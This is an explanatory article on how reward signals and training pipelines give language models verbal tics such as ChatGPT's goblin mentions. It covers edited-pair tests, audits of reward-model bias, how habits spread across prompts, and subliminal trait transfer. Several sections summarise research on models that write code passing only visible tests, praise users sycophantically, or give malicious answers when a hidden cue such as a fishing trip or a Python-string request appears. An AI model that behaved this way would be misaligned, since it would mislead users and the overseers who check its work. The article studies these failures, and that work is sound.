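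Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reward signal gives 0.6 to every playful response and 0.2 to every plain one, and nothing extra for "goblin". Half of all responses are playful. The word appears in 10% of the playful responses and 1% of the plain ones, so about 91% of the responses that contain it are playful. Responses with the word average 0.56 and the others average 0.39. The 0.17 gap comes entirely from the tone, and collecting more responses would only make the estimate of 0.17 more precise. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about reward models in general.

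A better test is to change only the word and score both versions. For example, the investigator might take a response that blames "a goblin in your config file" and change the phrase to "an error in your config file".

For example, with invented numbers again, an investigator edits 200 responses in this way. The version with the word scores 0.08 higher on average, and the 200 differences have a standard deviation of 0.4. The standard error of the average is

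0.4 / √200 ≈ 0.028

and the 95% interval is 0.08 ± 1.96 × 0.028, or about 0.02 to 0.14. The interval excludes zero, so the reward signal probably does favour the version with the word.

The size of the effect is less certain. In the earlier formula, the bonus multiplies the word's odds by exp(bonus/β). A bonus between 0.02 and 0.14 would multiply them by 1.2 to 4 if β = 0.1, and by about 3 to 1,000 if β = 0.02. Halving the width of the interval for the bonus would take four times as many pairs.

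Two hundred pairs are enough because each pair compares two versions of the same response. If the scores of unrelated responses have a standard deviation of 1, comparing 200 responses that contain the word with 200 different ones that don't gives a standard error of 0.1, which is too large to distinguish a difference of 0.08 from noise.

Replacing "goblin" with "an error" removes the joke as well as the creature, so a lower score might mean only that the reward signal favours jokes. Replacing it with "wizard" keeps the whimsy and tests whether the signal favours goblins in particular. Swapping an unrelated word for a synonym shows how much the score moves after any small edit. An investigator can make all three edits to the same responses.

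A search and replace is usually enough to change a single word, with a quick check that the sentence still makes sense. To change a tone or a sentence pattern, researchers usually have a language model rewrite the response, but the model tends to change other things too. Reber and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors, whichever trait it was rewriting, so they rewrite each response twice. Suppose a playful response with typing errors scores 1.00, playfulness adds 0.08 to the score, and correcting the errors adds 0.05.

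| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original, playful with errors | 1.00 |
| First rewrite, plain with errors corrected | 0.97 |
| Second rewrite, playful again with errors corrected | 1.05 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that playfulness is worth only 0.03. Comparing the two rewrites gives the true value of 0.08, because both have the corrections. Reber and colleagues prove that the method works on average if the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the edit and add to the score. The method would fail if, for example, the rewriter lengthened responses whenever it made them playful.

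Removing a word from responses that contain it can also give a different result from adding it to responses that don't. Removal measures the bonus in places where the model itself wrote the word. That is closer to training, since RL can reward only what the model writes.

### An edited test of a real tic

Peng and colleagues ran this kind of test on a Mandarin construction that means "not X, but Y". Readers of Chinese chatbot text complain about it because the X is often something nobody had suggested. Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as a sample of human writing. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5.5 classify 307 of the models' uses by a set of written rules, then audited the results. Of these uses, 1.3% were wrong or misleading and 52.8% were unnecessary. Among human writers, 33.3% were unnecessary, but that sample had only 33 uses.

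The researchers made two edited versions of each answer, one with the same content in the order "Y, not X" and one that kept only Y. Five reward models scored the original and the edited versions. When the construction was unnecessary, three of the five (FsfairX, Skywork and OffsetBias) scored the original above the reordered version in 68.3% to 76.8% of comparisons, excluding ties. The preference remained, at 73.1% to 78.3%, among pairs that another language model had rated equal on general quality. ArmoRM had a weaker preference for the original, and InternLM2 favoured the reordered version.

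Reordering is a cleaner test than deletion because it leaves the content unchanged. After deletion, a preference for the original over the version with only Y might just be a preference for more information.

Two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, also compared the versions as judges, with their choices converted to a scale where 0.5 is a tie. Where the context gave no reason to mention X, Claude scored the original at 0.63 against the version with only Y and at 0.56 against the reordered version. GPT-6.1-sol was nearly neutral, at about 0.52 for both. Neither judge's preference depended measurably on whether the context called for the construction, even though Claude had separated needed from unneeded uses when it applied the rules. A developer who used a judge like Claude as a reward signal would reward the construction whether or not it was needed.

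### What audits of reward models have found

An edited test requires a word or phrase that is already under suspicion. Other researchers have audited reward models more broadly, and their methods could find preferences nobody has thought to check. The table lists the kinds of bias that Fein and colleagues found in their five reward models.

| Preference | Test result | Effect of the repair |
|---|---|---|
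| Length | An older model, DeBERTa, favoured long answers. Several newer ones favoured short answers, sometimes over correct ones. | The bias shrank |
| Confidence | All five preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure". | The bias shrank |
| Position | Preferences varied by 2% to 28% with the place of the answer in a list. | The variation shrank in three models |
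| Agreement with the user | On questions they could answer, the models sided with a user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. | Harmful agreement fell only at the cost of helpful agreement or other losses |
| Style of particular language models | Scores correlated with how typical a response was of one model's writing, by about 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. | The researchers consider the bias too entangled with content for a simple fix |

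The developers of the newer models curated their training data to remove a preference for long answers, but this overcorrected the bias, and the models penalised long answers instead. The result on style may matter most for verbal tics, because a reward model that favours text resembling one family of language models could reward the words that family overuses, even if no annotator preferred them.

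Fein and colleagues repair a reward model by editing its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They average the activations for responses with the unwanted feature, such as being long, and subtract the average for responses without it. The difference is a direction that represents the feature. Before the model calculates a score, they remove the part of the activations that lies along that direction. In DeBERTa, this reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07.

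Applying the repairs for length, confidence and position together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2, a standard test of reward models, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues accepted any loss under five points, a generous margin because about five points separate the top five models on that test's leaderboard. They also did not train a language model on the repaired rewards, so we don't know whether the repair would keep a habit from forming. An investigator could build such a direction from responses with and without "goblin", but the study did not test single words.

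In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different rankings. One put forms of "love" at the top, and the other put "freedom" first. The first model also gave a high rank to "sonder", a word a writer invented in 2012 for the realisation that every stranger has a life as vivid as one's own. A language model trained on that reward might well start using the word. Some models gave very low scores to "homosexuals" and other words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues think this is because such words appear disproportionately in the rejected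 responses of preference data. If so, the responses a word appears in can affect its score as much as its meaning does.

Most of the models also scored common English words higher than rare ones, which the researchers suspect comes from the pretrained models underneath. This makes the cause harder to find, because developers build reward models from language models, and a preference for a word can start in pretraining text and carry over into the reward. The method is also limited for studying tics, since a word that scores well as a complete answer may not raise the reward when it appears inside a sentence.

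He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model to describe in words the behaviours that might explain why a reward model scored one response higher than another. The model sees both responses and is told which scored higher. A second language model adds each suggested behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation succeeds if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. The researchers train the first model further on its successes and failures.

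In a test on the reward model FsfairX with 300 new response pairs, 48.4% of the best explainer's suggestions passed both checks, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's. Because more than half failed, an investigator should treat a suggestion as a lead to test. The method also produced six suspicious patterns from only 50 pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. These included padding, formal wording, repetition of the user's details and precise-sounding confidence figures. A word used in 1.5% of responses would appear in only one or two of those 100 responses, which is too few to form a pattern.

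He and colleagues also repaired the reward models with further training. They inserted the suspicious patterns into responses that people had rejected and trained the models to keep preferring the better response. As a control, they trained other copies on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial features.

| Reward model | Original | Ordinary extra data | Targeted data |
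|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

For two of the models, ordinary data produced more than half of the improvement, so the targeted part of the repair added only 2.5 to 3 points. Skywork barely changed, and its score on the test's sycophancy questions fell from 79.5% to 77.1%. Fein and colleagues used a quite different method and also found sycophancy hard to remove.

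### When checkpoints and rewards are closed

The developers of most leading commercial models publish neither intermediate checkpoints nor reward signals, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence. They can treat successive public releases as checkpoints. If a word becomes common between two releases built on the same base model, the later training caused the change. But developers often don't say whether two releases share a base model.

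A related open model is a poor substitute for the missing checkpoints. Huang and Cai identified the 20% of accounts on which the released Tülu 3 70B was most sensitive to pressure, then tried to predict them from other models. About 90% of the picks from Tülu's own DPO checkpoint were correct, compared with about 50% from a model trained by another route from the same base and about 20% expected by chance. Outsiders studying a closed model usually don't have even that close a relative. Open models can show that a type of training can produce a habit, but not that it produced the habit in the closed model.

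Outsiders can also score edited pairs with open reward models and commercial models as judges. If many of them show the same preference, it is more plausible that the developer's private reward shared it. A result from only one is weak evidence, since Peng and colleagues found that InternLM2 had the opposite preference from three other reward models.

One can also test the preferences of human annotators, as Juzek and Ward did, but this is expensive. Detecting a 52.4% preference with 80% power takes about 3,400 usable ratings, even if every rating is independent.

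The developer could settle much of the question without releasing a model by publishing the word's rate at each checkpoint, the average score difference in edited pairs, the weight of that reward signal in the total and the value of β. For example, if the score difference were 0.08, the weight 0.5 and β 0.02, the formula would predict that the word's odds grow by a factor of exp(0.08 × 0.5 / 0.02), or about 7. If the word had become forty times as common during that stage, the bonus for the word itself could explain only part of the rise, and the investigator would have to look for another cause, such as a reward for the playful tone that came with it.

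## How a habit spreads beyond the prompt it was rewarded under

A habit can spread to prompts where its reward never applied, and identifying the reward doesn't explain why. OpenAI gave the Nerdy reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, yet people using other settings also saw the model mention goblins. Researchers have since trained small open models to mention goblins under various prompts. In some of these models the habit stayed almost entirely under the training prompt, while in others it was nearly as common under other prompts.

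### One set of weights

A model uses the same weights under every prompt, and a system prompt changes only the activations. Training that makes "goblin" more likely under the Nerdy prompt therefore changes weights that also help choose the next word when there is no system prompt.

The last step of a prediction shows how this works. The model has a list of activations, h, that represents the text so far, and a list of weights, w, for each token. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the products gives the token's score, w · h, and the odds of the token are proportional to exp(w · h). A training step that makes "goblin" more likely in a Nerdy conversation with activations h₁ changes the word's weights to w + c × h₁, where c is a small positive number. In another conversation with activations h₂, the word's score then rises by

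c × (h₁ · h₂)

The increase depends on the cosine similarity between the two lists of activations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In an invented example, training raises the score of "goblin" by 4 under the Nerdy prompt, which multiplies its odds by 55. If all the lists have the same length, the score rises by 3.6 in a conversation with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the Nerdy ones, which multiplies the odds by 37. At a similarity of 0.1, the odds are multiplied by only 1.5.

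Real training also changes the weights in earlier layers, so it can teach the model to respond to some feature that only the Nerdy prompt produces. In that case, the habit doesn't spread to other prompts. The training examples don't favour either outcome, because they all contain the Nerdy prompt.

### Measuring narrowness

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, the October 2026 paper with a laboratory version of the goblin habit, researchers train a model under one prompt, t, and count how often the habit appears under t and under a set of other prompts. If B(s, t) is the rate under prompt s in a model trained under t, then

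narrowness of t = B(t, t) − average of B(s, t) over the other prompts s

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". It then mentioned them in 56.0% of responses under that prompt and in 39.4% on average under the others, so narrowness, the difference between the two rates, was 16.6 percentage points. The average leaves out any prompt that explicitly asks for the habit. The test prompts included a version of the line that banned goblins in Codex, which probably lowered the average.

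A narrowness near zero can mean that the habit spread completely or that the model never learned it, so an investigator also needs to check the rate under the training prompt. The measure also doesn't account for proportional growth. In the earlier hypothetical example, a word becomes ten times as common both under the training prompt (from 1% to 10%) and elsewhere, and narrowness rises from 0.99 to 9.9 points.

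### The default persona

The paper's explanation for why some habits spread starts from the default persona, the character a model shows when no system prompt sets another. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, located this character inside three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They told each model to play 275 roles, such as an editor or a jester, and asked it 240 questions under five different prompts for each role. Another model checked which responses were in character, and the researchers averaged the activations over those responses to get a vector, or list of numbers, for each role.

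The direction along which these vectors differed most was nearly the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were at the other. The vector for the default persona was close to the consultants' end, no farther from it than 3% of the roles' full range. It was somewhere in the middle on the other main directions.

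This ordering of characters seems to come from pretraining text. Lu and colleagues found nearly identical directions when they fed the same responses to the base version of one of the models, Gemma 2 27B.

A nerdy, playful mentor is hard to place on such a map because teachers and tutors were among the roles close to the default in at least one model, while "flippant", "goofy" and "irreverent" were among the traits furthest from it.

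### The 120 models

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* proposes that the default persona also influences the model when it plays other characters. If a training prompt brings out a persona close to the default, training changes the part that all the characters share, and the habit spreads. Training on a prompt that brings out a distant character mostly changes that character, so the habit stays with it.

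The experiment used a separate fine-tuned model for each of the 120 combinations of four behaviours, 15 training prompts and two base models (Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly about maths problems, praising a user's answer before checking it, and writing code that passes only the visible tests. The prompts included personas such as the helpful assistant, an angel, a secretary and a homunculus, as well as a string of nonsense.

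Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt was from the default. They gave the model 10,000 web texts under the prompt and averaged the activations at the last token it read before replying, then did the same with no added prompt. The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two averages, measured in the model's middle layers. This requires no training, so a developer could calculate it before choosing which prompt to train under.

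Narrowness increased with distance, with an average correlation across the four behaviours of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. (The paper's abstract says that narrowness rises with similarity to the default persona, but the body measures distance.) Squaring these correlations suggests that distance accounts for about half of the variation in narrowness between prompts in Qwen and about a third in Llama. The evidence is weaker than 120 models might suggest, because the four behaviours used mostly the same prompts. There are only about 15 different distances per base model, and one or two unusual prompts could affect all four correlations.

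The researchers caution that distance predicts which training prompts will produce narrower habits than others, but not how far a given habit will spread. Under the playful-mentor prompt, for example, narrowness was 61.9 points for goblins, 26.0 for the sycophantic praise and 18.5 for the coding shortcut, although the distance was the same for all three.

### Personas or just fixed text?

A prompt might confine a habit without bringing out any persona. *Inoculation Prompting* showed that a trait becomes much rarer in normal use when the training examples include a prompt that asks for it. Models trained on Spanish responses in capital letters, under the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", later wrote in English but kept the capital letters.

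*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* describes a simpler mechanism, in which the model ties whatever it learns to any text that appears in every training example. The paper tests this by training models with irrelevant statements, such as one about the direction Venus spins. These statements suppressed some traits strongly in one of seven set-ups and moderately in four. They had the opposite effect in another, and the seventh was inconclusive. Each result came from a single training run, so the strength of the effect in any one set-up is uncertain.

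The same experiments compared one fixed prompt that asks for a trait with many rewordings of that prompt. With the rewordings, traits the fixed prompt had suppressed came back at least partly in five of the seven set-ups.

A side experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* suggests that the content of the prompt matters too. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, all with the same short prompt, and then tested it for harmful answers to questions on other subjects.

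| Fixed training prompt | Harmful answers under it | Average under other prompts | Narrowness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A session number | 57.1% | 48.8% | 8.2 |
| A random code | 60.7% | 49.3% | 11.4 |
| A date in 2031 | 60.8% | 40.3% | 20.5 |
| "You are a homunculus…" | 67.0% | 27.7% | 39.3 |

All four prompts were equally constant, so if only constancy mattered, they should have confined the behaviour to a similar degree. The homunculus persona confined it best. But this is one behaviour and four prompts, and the homunculus prompt is also the strangest text of the four, so either the character or the strangeness could explain the result. The distance measure can't separate these explanations, because it can be computed for a nonsense string as well as for a character.

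### Which part of the input the habit depends on

A chat model reads the system prompt, then the user's question, then a few markers that open its reply and are the same in every conversation. A habit that depends on the activations at these markers should appear under any system prompt, whereas one that depends on the activations at the system prompt should appear only under that prompt.

The researchers used activation patching to test which activations helped produce the habit. While the fine-tuned model read its training prompt and a question, they replaced its activations at one layer, either at the system prompt or at the markers, with those the model had for the same text before fine-tuning. If the habit then became rarer, the replaced activations had been helping to produce it.

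In models with a narrow goblin habit, patching the system prompt greatly reduced goblin mentions, while patching the markers did little. The model trained under the helpful-assistant prompt, whose habit had spread, showed the reverse. The coding shortcut depended more on the markers in most models, but more on the system prompt where the habit was narrower. Patching the middle layers had the largest effects. In Qwen3-4B trained under the helpful-assistant prompt, for example, patching the markers at layer 16 cut the coding shortcut from 72% to 46% of solutions.

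This result is consistent with a shared persona that acts through the shared markers, but it would look the same if the model had learned to treat a distinctive prompt as a trigger. Patching can't distinguish between these explanations because it shows which activations the habit depends on but not whether they represent a character.

### Earlier training under the default prompt

Training without a system prompt can change how a model behaves under almost any prompt. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B without a system prompt to accept harmful requests, and its acceptance rate rose from 0% to 100%. When a system prompt told it to refuse harmful requests, the fine-tuned model still accepted 26.2% of them, while the original model accepted none.

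They then asked whether training of this kind affects how far later habits spread. They taught a model a behaviour under the default prompt in the first stage, then continued training it under a different prompt in the second. The table shows the results when both stages taught the goblin habit, averaged over three second-stage prompts.

| Training | Goblin rate under the second-stage prompt | Average rate under other prompts |
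|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Second stage only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Both stages | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Earlier training cut narrowness from 63.5 points to 4.8. Part of that drop was inevitable, because the first stage had already put goblins into 46.4% of responses under other prompts. The increase during the second stage is a fairer test. Training under the second prompt raised the rate elsewhere by 21.6 points, to 68.0%, whereas without the first stage that rate ended at only 0.4%. So the earlier training did make the later training spread further, though by less than the drop in narrowness suggests.

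The comparison is cleaner when the two stages teach different behaviours. After first-stage training on goblins, the narrowness of the sycophantic praise fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points, although the first stage had not taught praise. The goblin training had also moved the second-stage prompts closer to the default persona. The size of the drop varied across other pairs of behaviours.

A further experiment deliberately changed the distance. In the first stage, the researchers trained the model to respond to 8,000 ordinary web texts under the playful-mentor prompt just as it would under the default prompt. For comparison, they trained it to imitate its own responses under other personas. In the second stage, they taught it one of three behaviours under the playful-mentor prompt.

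| First stage under the playful-mentor prompt | Distance from default | Goblin narrowness | Sycophancy narrowness | Coding-shortcut narrowness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Imitate the default persona | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Imitate an angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Imitate a competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |

Moving the prompt closer to the default made all three behaviours spread further, as the theory predicts. Narrowness nearly disappeared for the sycophantic praise and the coding shortcut. But some of the smaller changes could be noise, because when the researchers instead trained two unrelated personas to match, sycophancy narrowness still fell to 16.9 and coding-shortcut narrowness rose to 26.0.

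The goblin habit fits the theory worst. The first stage removed 94% of the prompt's distance from the default persona, but narrowness fell by only about a sixth. The competitor persona also broadened the habit more than the angel did, even though it left the prompt further from the default. In these experiments, earlier training on goblins contributed much more to the habit's spread than closeness to the default persona did.

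### Why ChatGPT's goblins spread

The playful-mentor prompt is word for word the first sentence of the Nerdy prompt. In the laboratory, training under the playful-mentor prompt produced a narrow goblin habit, but OpenAI reported that the habit grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. These results conflict less than they seem to.

One reason is that OpenAI described relative growth, while narrowness is a difference between rates. GPT-5.4's goblin mentions were also narrow by the laboratory's measure. Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did, so narrowness must have been about 99% of the Nerdy rate, whatever that rate was. For the laboratory's second-stage models without earlier training, the ratio was about 160 to one.

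Even with a gap that wide, many mentions occur without the training prompt when few people use it. If a chatbot mentioned goblins at the laboratory's rates (63.8% with the prompt and 0.4% without it) and 2.5% of its responses used the prompt, as with Nerdy, about a fifth of all goblin mentions would come from the other 97.5%. In ChatGPT, the actual share was a third.

But narrow learning doesn't explain why the habit grew in GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy setting. If the habit had depended on the Nerdy prompt, it should have nearly disappeared. Several differences between the laboratory and OpenAI's training could account for the growth.

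Earlier training is the most promising explanation for spread within a single run. ChatGPT used "goblin" more often in ordinary conversations after GPT-5.1, so the Nerdy reward in later models may have reinforced a word that the default persona already favoured. The two-stage experiments show that such earlier training makes a habit spread, but their first stage put the word into more than 40% of responses. Nobody has tested whether the effect holds when the first stage leaves the word in, say, one response in a thousand.

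Reusing rollouts could explain the rise in creature words in GPT-5.5. OpenAI found many of these words in that model's SFT data but didn't say whether the examples kept the Nerdy prompt. If OpenAI removed it, the model would have learned the playful responses under the default prompt. Reuse can't explain the habit's growth outside the Nerdy prompt during the RL run that produced the rollouts.

The training method also differed, since all 120 models learned by SFT from examples of the behaviour, while the Nerdy reward acted through RL. The paper does include an RL experiment, in which Qwen3-4B learned to cheat on coding problems under an expert-Python-programmer prompt. It cheated in 49.8% of solutions under that prompt and in 50.0% on average under three others, one of which forbade cheating. So a habit learned through RL can spread completely. But the coding shortcut spread just as completely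 after SFT under the helpful-assistant prompt, so the behaviour or the ordinary prompt may explain the spread, rather than RL. An RL run that rewarded goblins under the playful-mentor prompt would be a closer test, but the researchers didn't run one.

The goblin examples may have made the habit narrower. Qwen3-4B wrote them under the playful-mentor prompt with an added instruction to include a goblin. A model trained on them under the playful-mentor prompt therefore already wrote in roughly the right style and only had to learn to add the goblin, while a model trained under a plainer prompt also had to learn the playfulness. The playful-mentor result might be a special case among the 15 prompts for this reason.

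Model size is a weaker explanation. ChatGPT's models are presumably far larger than the laboratory models, which have 4 and 8 billion parameters, but large models can also learn narrow habits. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful chat. Training on insecure code alone is known to make a model give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. With the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to general questions were malicious, but 25.0% were when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the code examples.

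This result makes it harder to explain why goblins became more common outside Nerdy, since OpenAI's training must also have mixed Nerdy responses with much other material. The difference may be that the ordinary chat data showed the model how to answer without malice, while a reward in OpenAI's RL that ignored mentions of creatures would not have discouraged them in other conversations.

OpenAI hasn't published enough to choose between these explanations, and more than one could be right. No one has reported how far the full Nerdy prompt is from the default persona in any of OpenAI's models. The prompt's later sentences ask for critical thinking as well as playful language, so they could move it closer to the default or further from it. If the company trained with many rewordings of its personality prompts, that alone might have let the habit spread.

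### Contexts other than a system prompt

The researchers acknowledge that they tested only fixed system prompts. A context can also come from a user's tone, a document or several turns of conversation, and they leave open whether distance from the default persona predicts anything in those cases. Other experiments show that models tie habits to such cues.

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and used no special system prompt. The model gave no malicious answers to general questions. When the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were malicious, compared with none for a road trip. The subject of the conversation triggered the malicious answers, so the model would have passed a test that used only general questions.

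The cue can be an even smaller detail. *Chunky Post-Training* reports that GPT-5.1 answered a list of ordinary suggestions ("If it's sunny, go for a walk") with computer code. The researchers couldn't inspect its training data, but the repeated "if" seems to have triggered a habit that belongs in programming. When they reworded prompts that had caused failures like this one, the models still failed at nearly the same rate, so the habits don't depend on exact wording.

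ChatGPT's goblin mentions may have followed cues of this kind. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions rose more in personality settings that more closely resembled Nerdy. Distance from the default persona doesn't explain that order, because it predicts that the Default setting would change the most after Nerdy itself. The activation sketch predicts the observed order, since a word's score rises more in conversations that are more similar to those that earned the reward.

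An average over many test prompts can hide how far a habit has spread. If it spreads only to casual, joking conversations, a test set made up mostly of prompts involving secretaries, merchants and journalists will understate how often it affects people who write to a chatbot casually. An investigator should include prompts that resemble the training context in tone or subject but leave out the system prompt, and report the rate for each type separately.

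## How a habit passes into later models

GPT-5.5 may have inherited some of its creature words from earlier models. A habit can pass from one model to the next in four ways.

Habits pass most directly through the weights. If developers start training a new model from a copy of an old one, it begins with the old one's habits, even if the new training data contains no examples of them.

A habit can also pass through text when developers fine-tune a new model on an earlier model's responses. OpenAI proposed this feedback loop, and its search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with creature words.

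Preference data can remain in use after the model that wrote its responses has been replaced. If the winning responses in an old set of pairs tend to mention goblins, training on that set reinforces the word in every model, including one that started from clean weights and clean SFT examples.

Finally, an earlier model can act as the judge. The new model is then not trained on any of the judge's writing, so the judge's preferences can reach it only through the scores.

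### A simple model of reuse

The text route allows a habit to build up over several models. The following formula is an illustration, not a description of any real training process:

next rate = (1 − s) × b + s × a × current rate

Here s is the share of the training data written by the previous model, and b is the background rate of the word in the rest of the data. The amplification a is the factor by which the reward raises the word's rate in the reused part.

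The rate settles where the next rate equals the current one, at (1 − s) × b / (1 − s × a), provided that s × a is below 1. If s × a is 1 or more, the rate grows with every model. The table uses invented numbers, with s = 0.5, b = 1 per 100,000 responses and a starting rate of 10 per 100,000.

| Amplification (a) | After 1 model | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
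| 1 (no reward) | 5.5 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 2.2 | 11.5 | 13.2 | 19.2 | 33.9 | keeps growing |

At a = 1.5 the habit fades to 2 per 100,000, which is still twice the background rate. At a = 2.2 it grows, and the formula sets no upper limit, although a real word can't appear in more than 100% of responses. The habit grows when a exceeds 1/s, which is 2 here. In the earlier example, a bonus of 0.1 with β = 0.1 multiplied the word's odds by 2.7, so even that small bonus would be enough. If only a tenth of the data came from the previous model, a would have to exceed 10.

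In the first row, developers remove the reward but keep reusing responses. The word becomes less common, but the next model still uses it more than five times as often as it appears in the background text.

The formula applies the amplification only to the reused text. If the new model also goes through RL with the same reward, the background part grows too. The turning point stays the same, but the rate at a = 1.5 settles at 3 instead of 2.

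The choice of examples can also raise *a* above 1, even without a reward. Suppose that 2.5% of the reused responses came from the Nerdy prompt (its share of ChatGPT's responses) and that the developers removed the prompt before fine-tuning. Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the others, so the reused set would mention them about 2.9 times as often as non-Nerdy responses alone (0.975 + 0.025 × 78). A model that imitated this set would learn the higher rate as its default.

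### Copying the text or keeping the weights

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether training each model on the previous model's answers is enough alone to strengthen a trait. They fine-tuned the first model on a small seed set to give it one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or a mystical tone. That model answered open-ended questions about personal dilemmas, the researchers fine-tuned the next model on its answers, and so on. Every model started from the same original weights, so only the text could pass on the trait. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a run as amplification if the score reached 15 points above the first model's score in any cycle from the fourth on.

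The traits mostly held steady or faded. With enough examples, the mystical tone lasted for at least 20 cycles without growing. Amplification was rare and fragile. The optimistic trait grew when the seed set had 24 examples and each later model learned from 30 or 40 answers, but with 26 seed examples it almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. The growth did not recur in any of ten reruns that started from the same seeded model but used new random seeds for the later steps. Amplified models also wrote worse, and the most optimistic one eventually produced mostly strings of lucky emojis.

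In these experiments, s is 1 because all the fine-tuning data came from the previous model, and a is about 1 or less. Plain imitation therefore seems unlikely to make a word more common from one model to the next. An increase has to come from something else, such as a reward, a biased choice of examples or shared weights.

The researchers used DPO to test the effect of shared weights. In each round, the preferred responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. When each round continued from the previous round's weights, the optimistic and mystical traits grew across a wide range of settings, in some runs to an extreme, while the answers generally stayed coherent. When each round restarted from the original weights, the traits mostly did not grow. A trait grew in only one restarted set-up, and its growth stopped after the second round.

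One reason may be the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Roe and colleagues measured it from the checkpoint that began each round, so it did not count how far the lineage had moved in earlier rounds. Repeating RL with the same reward has an effect similar to lowering β, the penalty's weight.

The restarted runs are the closest available test of whether a habit can pass through preference data, since the pairs favoured the trait but the weights carried nothing over from earlier rounds. They don't quite match the reuse of old pairs, because each round used new pairs in which the latest model wrote the preferred responses. The design also assumes that annotators always choose the newer model's answer, which is a stronger and more consistent preference than a small bonus for one word. No published experiment seems to have trained several generations of models on the same old pairs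 and tracked a habit through them.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Roe and colleagues' training examples expressed the trait openly. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text that never mentions it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the procedure, which has four steps:

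1. A system prompt tells one model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. A second model, the student, learns from the surviving lists by ordinary SFT, without the prompt about cats.

When asked about its favourite animal, the student may then name cats much more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and less consistently in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or reasoning instead of numbers. It appeared only when the teacher and student shared a base model or behaved very similarly.

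*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for both the effect and its limits. A steering vector is a list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour in a particular direction when added to its activations. The prompt about cats has much the same effect on the teacher as adding such a vector. The vector makes the teacher talk about cats and also slightly changes which numbers it writes, in ways that depend on that model's internals. A student with the same internals can predict those numbers better by learning a similar vector, which makes it talk about cats too.

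Their experiments mostly support this. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Cancelling the student's learned vector removed more than half of its new preference, so the vector is not the whole explanation. In Qwen, directly adding the vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs never made that animal a favourite, and preferences for these animals did not pass to students through numbers either. The explanation also accounts for why the transfer needs a shared model. Steering OLMo with its own vector for a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written under the same trait.

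### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

Most of the open-model experiments used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The addition is the product of two thin matrices, and their width, called the rank, limits how many independent changes the training can make. Full fine-tuning can change every weight independently.

Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks. Preferences for cats transferred best at rank 8, and those for owls, eagles and wolves at rank 64. The effect was weak or absent at very low or very high ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA and an unstable way to transmit behaviour.

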